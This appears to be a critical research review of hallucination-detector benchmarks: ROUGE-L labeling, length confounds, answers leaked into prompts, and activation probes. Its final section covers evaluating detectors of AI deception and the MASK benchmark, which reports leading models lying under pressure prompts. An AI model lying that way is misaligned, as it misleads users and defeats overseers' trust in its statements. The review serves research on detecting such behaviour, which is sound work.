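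Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi go further in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), concluding that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness. They tested four uncertainty-based detectors on 16 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The detectors' scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. Their conclusion is therefore somewhat too strong, although none of the four detectors reliably distinguished right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

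One remedy is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A probe on the model that wrote the answers scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, and adding a probe on a second model raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs labeled examples, and it will still miss mistakes that both models share.

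### What benchmarks count as a hallucination

Researchers test semantic entropy and many other methods as "hallucination detectors", but the benchmarks they use differ in what they count as hallucination. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare these benchmarks by the type of error, its source and the unit of text labeled.

The main distinction between types of hallucination is whether they are failures of factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world, or of faithfulness, which is support from a particular source. OpenAI's ChatGPT test measures factuality, while Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness. The *Nature* tests concerned factuality, but the detector itself measures whether answers agree with each other, not whether they are true or supported by a source. Agreement is only indirect evidence that the answers are true.

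Errors can be natural, semi-natural or synthetic. Natural errors occur when a model does its ordinary task. Researchers elicit semi-natural errors by making mistakes more likely, for example by withholding a document the model needs. They create synthetic errors directly, often by altering correct text. Errors planted to test an AI judge are one example.

By this classification, some of the *Nature* tests were semi-natural. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with some of the question sets, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. So the results may not apply to a product that gives its model the relevant documents. Synthetic errors would suit semantic entropy even less, because the entropy of a question stays the same if a researcher changes the date in a correct answer.

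A detector can flag whole responses, single claims or spans (marked stretches of text). One that flags only whole responses may be good enough for deciding which answers to withhold, but it can't show an editor which words to correct.

Belikova and Rykov express the consequence as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

S(d; B) = average over B of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

The detector d receives a question x, an answer y and any evidence E that the benchmark B supplies. Π converts the detector's output into the benchmark's format, for instance by applying a threshold or splitting an answer into claims. The scoring rule μ compares the result with the reference label ℓ. The score S depends on both the detector and the benchmark, because B determines the questions, labels and scoring rule. The formula doesn't strictly cover AUROC, which compares pairs of answers, but AUROC also depends on both.

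*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under a single protocol. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, depending on the model, compared with the 0.79 originally reported. Li and colleagues used five samples per question and different models, datasets and labels, so the lower scores are not a failed replication. The results for arithmetic differ even more. Liew and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.90 on SVAMP, a set of word problems, while *OpenHalDet* reports an average of 0.51 to 0.62 on SVAMP and GSM8K. The labeling method and any giveaway cues in the test items can also change the score.

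### One prediction, scores from 0.27 to 1.00

A detector's score can change even when its output doesn't. Belikova and Rykov score one prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, each with its usual metric, and get results from 0.27 to 1.00.

For example, suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in May 1932, when it opened in March, and a detector highlights "in May 1932". If the benchmark labels whole sentences, the detector has found the false sentence and scores 1.00. If the annotators marked only "May", just 3 of the 11 highlighted characters are part of the error. A common metric divides the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators by the number marked by either, which gives 3/11, or 0.27.

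The range of 0.27 to 1.00 comes from a single illustration, so it doesn't show how much scores usually vary. Belikova and Rykov also measured the effect on 154 texts in which several people had marked the errors. They treated one person's marks as the prediction and combined the other people's marks into the reference. When the reference included everything that any of the others had marked, the same predictions scored 0.07 on average if the boundaries had to match exactly, and 0.75 under a new metric, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any prediction that lies inside a marked region.

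The new metric gives a perfect score to a detector that highlights one character inside each error. The paper that introduces it acknowledges this obvious weakness and recommends reporting the metric together with a measure of overlap. A span score means little unless the reader knows the annotation unit and the metric.

### The broad word and the narrow one

There is a good case for putting "hallucinations" in the title. Readers recognize the word, and people looking for ways to catch false answers would probably not search for "confabulation". "Hallucination" also covers errors that a model makes consistently, and a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether or not the model would repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues say the word became popular because it points to an important phenomenon, and their main test counted all wrong answers.

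The case for the narrow word is that different errors need different remedies. Asking the model again can expose a guess, but exposing a misconception it learned in training requires an outside source or at least another model. Farquhar and colleagues say that combining different mechanisms under one name is unhelpful. The broad word can also give false reassurance. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a way to flag "likely hallucinations" that is "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Low entropy does make an answer more likely to be right on average, but semantic entropy would not flag a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

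Ganesh and colleagues prefer the term "randomness" to "confabulation", which compares the model to a person. "Confabulation" also mixes a behavior with a cause. Farquhar and colleagues define it by variation between answers, which anyone can observe, but they later describe these errors as caused by a lack of knowledge, which is a construct. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise ties the term to insufficient knowledge. But a model can lack knowledge and still answer consistently. For example, a model that knows nothing about Masahito Noto might guess "baseball" every time because the sport is popular in Japan.

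The narrow meaning is better for stating results, preferably as a plain description instead of the technical word. A more accurate title would be "Detecting inconsistent errors in large language models using semantic entropy". The main result could read: "When a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, its answer is more likely to be wrong. In tests of six open models on short factual and arithmetic questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers. It cannot detect a false answer that the model gives every time." A product that uses the method should report to users that the model's answers were consistent, not that it found no hallucinations.

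## Hallucination detectors scored by word overlap

The main tests of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to decide which answers were wrong. Many tests of other detectors used ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors against both ROUGE-L labels and labels from an LLM judge, and most did worse against the judge's labels. The paper usefully corrects earlier research, but it has measurement problems of its own.

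### How ROUGE-L labels an answer

ROUGE began in 2004 as a way to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the answer has n words, the reference answer has r words and the shared sequence has s words, then precision is s/n and recall is s/r. The usual version of the score is their harmonic mean:

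ROUGE-L = 2s / (n + r)

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score was above 0.3. *INSIDE* (2024), which introduced a detector called Eigenscore, used a cutoff of 0.5. Both papers used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose reference answers were mostly single words or short phrases. According to *INSIDE*, the models' answers were too. Word overlap is a tolerable test when both texts are that short.

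Models trained as assistants often answer in full sentences. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer was "1813", so the two texts share one word and the ROUGE-L score is 2 / (12 + 1), or 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, every answer of six or more words falls below that cutoff, because its score is at most 2 / (6 + 1), or 0.29. A wrong answer can also pass, as when "23 episodes" scored 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

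The choice of cutoff affects the results too. In one test in *INSIDE*, Eigenscore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835 when the cutoff went from 0.3 to 0.7, with the same detector and answers. A better cutoff would not solve the problem. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared cutoffs against a person's labels for 900 answers from three models. The cutoffs that best matched the labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below those in common use, and even with these, agreement with the person's labels was only 0.40 to 0.48 (kappa).

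### The re-test

Janiak and colleagues had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. In the main test, they instructed the models to answer as briefly as possible, but the models often did not. GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. To check these labels, three people independently labeled 200 of the answers, agreeing with one another at a kappa of 0.799.

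These are the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to the NQ-Open questions:

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| eRank | How varied the model's internal activations are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | How much the activations differ between ten answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | How much ten answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
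| Length alone | How long the answer is | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length alone beat every detector. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of these answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

This was the worst case for several detectors. Janiak and colleagues made 36 such comparisons (six detectors, two models and three question sets). The AUROC fell in 28 and rose in eight. On Llama's answers, three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better on average with the judge's labels. The phrase "steep performance drops across all methods" in the paper's conclusion is therefore too strong.

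### Answer length as a confound

Wrong labels don't always favor one detector over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labeling errors unrelated to a detector's scores only add noise and pull its AUROC toward 0.5. But if the labels and the detector share a bias, the AUROC can be systematically too high or too low.

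Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Suppose also that the labeling method marks every long answer as hallucinated and labels the short ones correctly. It then labels 70 answers as hallucinated (50 long and 20 short) and 30 as correct, all of them short. Measured against these labels, the same detector has an AUROC of 50/70 + ½ × 20/70, or about 0.86.

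Several real detectors share this bias. Janiak and colleagues found that Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, and eRank at 0.763 and 0.803. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly, at 0.436 and 0.631.

They also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, partly because repetition changes the labels. A correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.5, but repeating the answer once lowers the score to 2/7, or 0.29, and it is then labeled a hallucination. The paper does not name the detector used in this experiment, though two of the three starting scores match those of perplexity.

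Length still has some value when the labels are better. In a second test, the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, and GPT-4o mini again supplied the labels. On Mistral's answers, the average length of ten responses had a mean AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. On Llama's, the variation in length scored 0.751, compared with 0.747 for Eigenscore and 0.773 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore had no advantage over simply measuring response length. The paper also claims that length can match or exceed semantic entropy, but across the six combinations of model and question set, the best length measure tied it once and narrowly beat it once.

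Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. Across four models and four datasets, it did well when the labels came from word overlap but ranked last when they came from an LLM judge. Its usefulness probably depends on the model and the prompt. In one of Janiak and colleagues' experiments, asking for detailed answers instead of brief ones reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 60.4%. But the detailed answers had almost the same average length whether they were right or wrong, so length no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

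The paper contradicts itself about what this experiment shows. In the main text, the researchers call length a contributing cause of hallucination, but in an appendix they deny that it is a direct cause. The appendix is more convincing, because when the researchers reworded questions to be more ambiguous, the answers became longer and less accurate, so a difficult question can cause both. The judge may also have been more likely to reject long answers, which would make asking for detail look more harmful than it is.

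### Problems in the correction

The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in a conference version that November. The conference version added the experiments on detailed answers and ambiguous questions but did not fix most of the problems below.

Both versions report drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 in the table above. This is a drop of 0.268, or 31.5% of the original score. Janiak and colleagues got 45.9% by dividing by the lower score. By that method, a price that fell from $100 to $50 would have dropped by 100%. Another table in the paper divides by the original score. This is the main reason the same fall in eRank's average for Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another.

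Even 31.5% is hard to interpret, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity fell from 0.352 above guessing to 0.084 above it, losing 76% of its advantage, while semantic entropy lost 32% on the same questions. The headline percentage is wrong, but the loss may be more serious than that percentage suggests. The simplest remedy is to report both AUROC scores.

The 0.852 is also suspicious. Perplexity detectors normally flag improbable text. But Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.423), and ROUGE-L mostly rejected long answers, so perplexity should have done badly with ROUGE-L labels. One possible explanation is that the researchers reversed any detector that scored below 0.5. Of the 108 AUROCs in the full results of the main test, including those for length, 12 are between 0.50 and 0.52 and none is lower, which would be a strange coincidence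 without such reversals. If so, the headline result is for a detector that flags the most probable answers, and users would need labeled answers to know that they should reverse its scores.

Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers for the human check, all from Mistral on NQ-Open, to include a balanced share of cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. On this sample, ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.401 and the judge had a precision of 0.736, while both had a recall of 0.957. Because of this selection, these figures do not estimate how either method performs on ordinary answers. The judge flagged 61% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers but only about 46% of those in the sample.

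The sample is still good evidence that the judge was better than ROUGE-L. The published figures imply that people marked 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinated. The judge flagged 91 answers and ROUGE-L flagged 167, and each caught 67 of the 70. The judge therefore classified 173 answers correctly and ROUGE-L classified 97 correctly. This difference of 76 must come from answers on which the two methods disagreed. There were at most 142 of these, because 258 flags on 200 answers mean that both methods flagged at least 58 of the same answers. If there were 142 disagreements, the judge was right in 109 of them, or 77%. If there were fewer, it was right in a larger share.

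The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* twice states incorrectly that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. Its table shows low precision and high recall. The conference version corrects the first passage, but the paragraph after it still refers to ROUGE's "high precision".

Both versions also count refusals as hallucinations, even though a model that answers "I don't have enough information" has not presented anything false as fact. This hardly affects the headline result, because Mistral refused only 72 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in that test. It matters more when the prompt included sample answers, because Llama refused 692 of those questions, about 27% of the answers that the judge's labels count as hallucinated. A detector could score well there partly by recognizing refusals. *CHORD* (2026), a newer paper on hallucination detection, also uses an LLM judge but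 first separates abstentions from hallucinations.

Janiak and colleagues attribute their 0.3 cutoff to the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, but the ROUGE-L rule comes from *Semantic Uncertainty*. According to Santilli and colleagues, the *Nature* paper used 0.3 with a different word-overlap score, alongside its LLM judge. The *Nature* paper's main result relied on the judge, so the failure of ROUGE-L does not undermine that result.

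### What remains of the finding

None of these problems makes ROUGE-L a reliable measure of correctness. The formula alone shows that it rejects correct answers for being long, and both Santilli and colleagues and Valjakka and colleagues found that LLM judges can match human labels much better than ROUGE-L does. A high AUROC based on ROUGE-L labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds factual errors, at least when the answers are much longer than the references.

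Eigenscore's and eRank's scores fell the most consistently with the judge's labels. Eigenscore's average fell from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama and from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral, and eRank's fell by similar or larger amounts. Perplexity's score fell sharply for Mistral but not for Llama.

Semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose slightly on Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760. This is probably because it groups answers by meaning, so extra words raise the score only if they change the meaning. Its weaker correlation with length fits this explanation, but Janiak and colleagues did not test it. Length also cannot explain all the results, because perplexity correlated with length at 0.841 on Llama, yet its average there rose slightly.

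Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge is an improvement only if the judge applies the right definition. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a judge with two prompts. When they asked it whether the reference answer supported the response, it tended to reject true details that the short reference omitted, and its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31. When they asked it whether the response was factually correct, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78.

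GPT-4o mini's prompt in the re-test has the opposite weakness. One of its examples accepts an answer with details that are not in the reference, and the prompt has no instruction to check such details. If a model gave the right year for *Pride and Prejudice* but named Charlotte Brontë as the author, the judge might well mark the answer correct. The conference version reports that the larger GPT-4.1 agreed closely with GPT-4o mini on the three question sets (kappas of 0.85 to 0.94). Both models compared answers with the same references, though, so their agreement does not show that either would catch a false detail.

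The results therefore support a claim about wrong answers to short questions, not about factual errors in general. They also show why reports should give the score for answer length alongside a detector's score. For semantic entropy, a report could say, "On short factual questions answered by two small models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 for predicting which answers GPT-4o mini would mark as incorrect or as refusals. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69."

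## Hallucination detectors tested with the answer in the prompt

Errors in word-overlap labels can inflate a detector's score, but a test with correct labels can also mislead if the text the detector reads reveals the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that this explains much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations from a model's internal states, the activations it computes as it reads or writes. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B, and ran four methods on two datasets for the other 11 models.

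### An answer that comes with its label

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a plausible wrong answer to each of 10,000 questions. One question was about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT wrote "Labour Party".

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of their six datasets, including HaluEval, put the correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt. In their example layout, a question about who opened the Royal Spa Centre would be followed by "[Correct: Conservative] [Hallucination: Labour Party]". Researchers then record the model's activations and train a detector on them. Activations encode the words the model has just processed, so the detector can learn to separate the answers by their tags, position or phrasing. It could therefore succeed without any signal of the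 model's uncertainty, even if the model could not answer the question itself.

HaluEval's own test shows the model one of the two answers, chosen at random, and asks whether it is hallucinated, so this description doesn't fit it. In a separate experiment, Li, Cheng and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the right answer for comparison, and its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. Other researchers use the same questions without supplying any answer. In *CHORD*, the model writes its own answer, and the hallucinated one is used only for grading. Where the fault occurs, it comes from how researchers set up the test, not from the questions.

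Even when the prompt supplies only one answer, its length can reveal its label. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that HaluEval's hallucinated answers average 66 characters and its right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers and 5% of the hallucinated ones have fewer than 25 characters. A rule that flags every answer of 25 or more characters would catch about 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 10% of the right answers, for an AUROC of about 0.925. The financial dataset in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) has a similar gap, with averages of 76.5 and 35.0 words.

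### The text-only control

To measure such cues, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control called TxtEmb that sees only the text of the answers. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rarer ones (a method called TF-IDF), and then compares the two answers:

score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The score is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a set of medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

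The formula can't be the whole method, because it gives one number per pair. The right answer and the hallucinated answer to a question would get the same score, and a test set made of such pairs would give an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers may have compared each answer with the reference instead, but then the control would have the correct answer, which makes it a poor test for giveaway wording. The answer lengths in *Chainpoll* are better evidence of a cue in HaluEval than the 0.98 result.

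Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a result as an artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. On HaluEval, this rule would flag even a perfect detector, which would score only 0.02 above the control. But it does not flag a detector that scored 0.87 there, because that score is far below the control's. It would make more sense to ask whether a method clearly beats the control, and to drop any dataset on which the control scores too high for that to be possible.

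The paper also applies the rule unevenly. DRIFT, a detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu invented, scored 0.96 on HaluEval and was not flagged, and their main table lists this as the best artifact-free result. A variant of DRIFT that scored 0.95 was flagged. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT's score of 0.73 is also within 0.05 of the control but has no flag.

A detector can match a text baseline without using the same cue. Suppose one detector flags long answers and another flags answers for which the model's uncertainty is high. If each catches 80 of 100 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 sound ones, both have an AUROC of 0.80, whether they catch the same 80 hallucinations or have only 60 in common. To find out whether a detector relies on the cue, researchers have to control for it or remove it, as they can when testing AI judges.

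Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT without the answer in the prompt. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. This is the best evidence in the paper, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model's natural errors were harder to detect than planted ones.

The paper's larger figure, an inflation of "up to 0.43", has weaker support. It seems to come from the medical dataset, where a combination of four methods scored 0.979 and the best of the four is listed at 0.548. Both scores are from tests with the answer in the prompt, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the answer raised the scores.

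### The results on HaluBench

Hussain and Kantarcioglu rest their main conclusions on two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they call "live-generated". By this they mean that the model answers freely and someone labels the answers afterwards. These are some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.77 | not reported |
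| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA, a 2023 method, is a probe on one layer's activations at the last word of the answer. DRIFT is a probe on the differences between several upper layers. On HaluBench, both averaged 0.879 over the 12 models. A simpler version of DRIFT, which uses the layers without calculating the differences, averaged 0.883. Calculating the differences is what makes DRIFT new, but it added nothing measurable, as is more or less acknowledged in the paper.

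The paper reports that most established methods perform near chance, with these two probes as the consistent exceptions. That is too harsh a summary of the HaluBench results, where only seven of the 21 methods with a score were between 0.50 and 0.62. A fairer criticism is that 14 of the 21 failed to beat the text-only control.

The description "live-generated" doesn't fit HaluBench. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) assembled the benchmark from six existing datasets. For each of four datasets, they combined 500 correct answers with 500 that GPT-4o had altered, after a prompt asking how to change the right answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". The fifth, HaluEval, supplied 10,000 examples, about two-thirds of the benchmark. Only the 900 responses from the sixth, RAGTruth, are answers that models wrote during an ordinary task.

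In the four altered datasets, an answer is labeled as hallucinated because GPT-4o was asked to make it wrong. Expert annotators checked 200 of these items, and Ravi and colleagues report agreement of 0.94. PARALLAX incorrectly states that the labels come from an automated judge. It seems to be referring to Lynx, the model that HaluBench was built to test.

PARALLAX used 500 HaluBench items but doesn't report which parts they came from. A random sample would include about 335 from HaluEval, a dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu themselves decided should carry no weight in their conclusions. The overlap may also explain why DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but only 0.31 to 0.35 after training on RAGTruth, the legal set or the medical set. The paper treats the 0.725 as successful transfer, but DRIFT may have been tested on more of the same data.

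Both probes clearly beat the text-only control, which scored 0.77 on HaluBench (a diagram in the paper wrongly shows about 0.50). But activations carry far more information about a text than a list of its words does, so the probes may just be better at recognizing deliberately wrong answers written by GPT-4o or ChatGPT. SAPLMA's scores are also hard to explain. It scored 0.54 on HaluEval but 0.91 on HaluBench, which is made mostly of HaluEval, and that gap makes little sense unless the two tests presented the answers differently.

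### Is RAGTruth unsolved?

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a better test of natural errors. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations.

The paper's table contradicts this. Activation variance, which measures how much the model's activations differ between ten sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.78, and PRISM had 0.39. The other 19 methods with a score were between 0.46 and 0.57. The paper sets aside 20% of each dataset for testing, which here would be 100 answers. With that few, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, so these 19 scores could reflect either guessing or a weak signal.

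Calling this test live is also a problem because Llama 3.3 was presumably reading answers that other models had written, and its activations could not reveal whether those models had been uncertain. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the RAGTruth responses came from three Llama 2 models, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of which is among the 12 models in PARALLAX. The human labels apply only to those original responses, and PARALLAX describes no new labeling.

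In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues had four models write their own answers to the RAGTruth tasks and used GPT-4o mini to label them. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the model, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX. MIND, another method that uses activations, scored 0.63 to 0.84, compared with 0.51. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because an AI judge labeled the *OpenHalDet* answers, but such large differences make it unlikely that PARALLAX's near-chance results are due to RAGTruth itself.

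The size of the training set may explain more. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a simple probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set. PARALLAX had at most 400 responses for training, and DRIFT takes 49,164 numbers as input for each answer. With so many inputs and so few examples, a probe can easily learn patterns that don't recur in the test set.

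Rathmayr and colleagues' result also complicates any claim about uncertainty. Their probe uses the activations of an "observer", a model that processes the documents, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. The probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the response, so it can't detect that model's uncertainty. It still worked on responses from all six models, and leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered its score by only about 0.02. A probe can thus succeed by comparing a response with its source, which is useful in a product but isn't evidence that a model's activations show when it is making something up.

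### Shortcuts that don't depend on wording

A detector can also exploit a feature of the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that estimates how far a model relies on the supplied documents rather than its own memory. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, writing summaries, and turning structured data into text. Hallucinations are much more common in the last.

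The published figures for Llama 2 7B imply that the test set had 150 responses per task, of which 123 were hallucinated in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization. Suppose a rule flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones (12.1%). Its AUROC is:

½ × (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712

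ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746 in its two versions, and SAPLMA scored 0.704. The rule nearly matched ReDeEP and slightly beat SAPLMA without using the response or the model's activations. Within single tasks, the version of ReDeEP that scored 0.733 overall scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. Its overall score was higher because most comparisons in the pooled test are between responses to different tasks.

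Detectors that read activations can easily take this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON, and a probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly. *OpenHalDet* reports one RAGTruth score for all tasks, so part of SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 may come from recognizing the type of task. The same could be true of the 0.78 for activation variance in PARALLAX. Differences between tasks can't explain the results in *Grounding Probes*, where the probes scored 0.77 to 0.88 within each task.

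Dubanowska and colleagues then tested whether detectors trained on RAGTruth worked on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. An ordinary linear probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, SAPLMA's from 0.75 to 0.55 and ReDeEP's from 0.73 to 0.52. Detectors trained on SQuAD transferred no better to RAGTruth. Their title fairly describes these tests, which mainly used Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their broader conclusion, that generalization is "currently out of reach", needs evidence from more datasets and from probes trained on more data. The observer probe transferred well to new writers, but a new writer on the same tasks is an easier test than a new dataset.

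### Controls for a claim about internal states

The claim that a method "detects hallucinations from internal states" covers both what the method detects and where the information comes from, and these need different controls.

To support the first claim, the model under test should write its own answers, with no reference answer in the input, and someone should label those answers afterwards. The report should give separate scores for each task, alongside the score of a simple rule based on task type or answer length. It should also include results on at least one dataset not used in training or tuning. Without such results, the claim should name the dataset, as in "detects unsupported statements in RAGTruth responses".

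Statistical tests can't replace these controls. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels to check that high scores were not due to luck. One of their methods passed easily, scoring 1.00 on HaluEval and 0.50 after shuffling, although they attribute the 1.00 to the answer in the prompt. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to a giveaway cue as well as to a real signal, so passing the test doesn't show which one the method used.

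The second claim needs a strong text-only baseline, preferably a language model trained on the same examples to classify the answers. Counting words is too weak a baseline, since almost any probe on a large model will beat it when meaning matters. Researchers can then test whether the activations add anything by training one classifier on the text alone and another on the text and activations. If the first scores 0.85 on new answers and the second scores 0.86, the activations add little to the text.

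Researchers can check this more directly by training the same kind of probe on the activations of a second model, of similar size, that only reads the answers. If the writer's activations predict errors clearly better than the reader's, they probably contain some information about the writer's mistakes that isn't in the text. If the two do equally well, the method may still be a good hallucination detector, but the report has no basis for attributing the method's success to the writer's uncertainty.

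## Deception detectors and the lack of trusted examples

Researchers can check a label in a hallucination dataset by looking up the fact or rereading the source. A label like "deceptive" is harder to check because it depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of AI deception that they can label with confidence, and so can't test whether a deception detector works.

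They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This excludes a model that invents a court case by mistake or writes a villain's lines for a novel. They leave out other misleading behavior, such as flattery, because developers can usually find it through ordinary testing. They count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does.

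### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. In passive deception, an animal misleads others just by its appearance, as a stick insect does with its shape. Conditioned deception comes from instinct or learning. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, while a dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. In complex deception, the only strategic kind, an agent acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing.

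To tell which kind the dog is engaged in, one could watch whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical. If it does, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what its audience knows and checking whether its behavior changes. Without such a test, the label is a guess. For example, researchers once trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model was probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

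### Playing a deceptive character

Developers train chatbots to be honest, so researchers often obtain deceptive examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale. It is meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy, since a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is inaccurate but honest.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model answers three neutral prompts about the proposition, with two related questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A separate "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, such as by making it a spokesperson for Boeing. An LLM judge extracts the model's position from each answer, and a program records a lie if the position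 under pressure contradicts the belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies. By this measure, ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of the examples.

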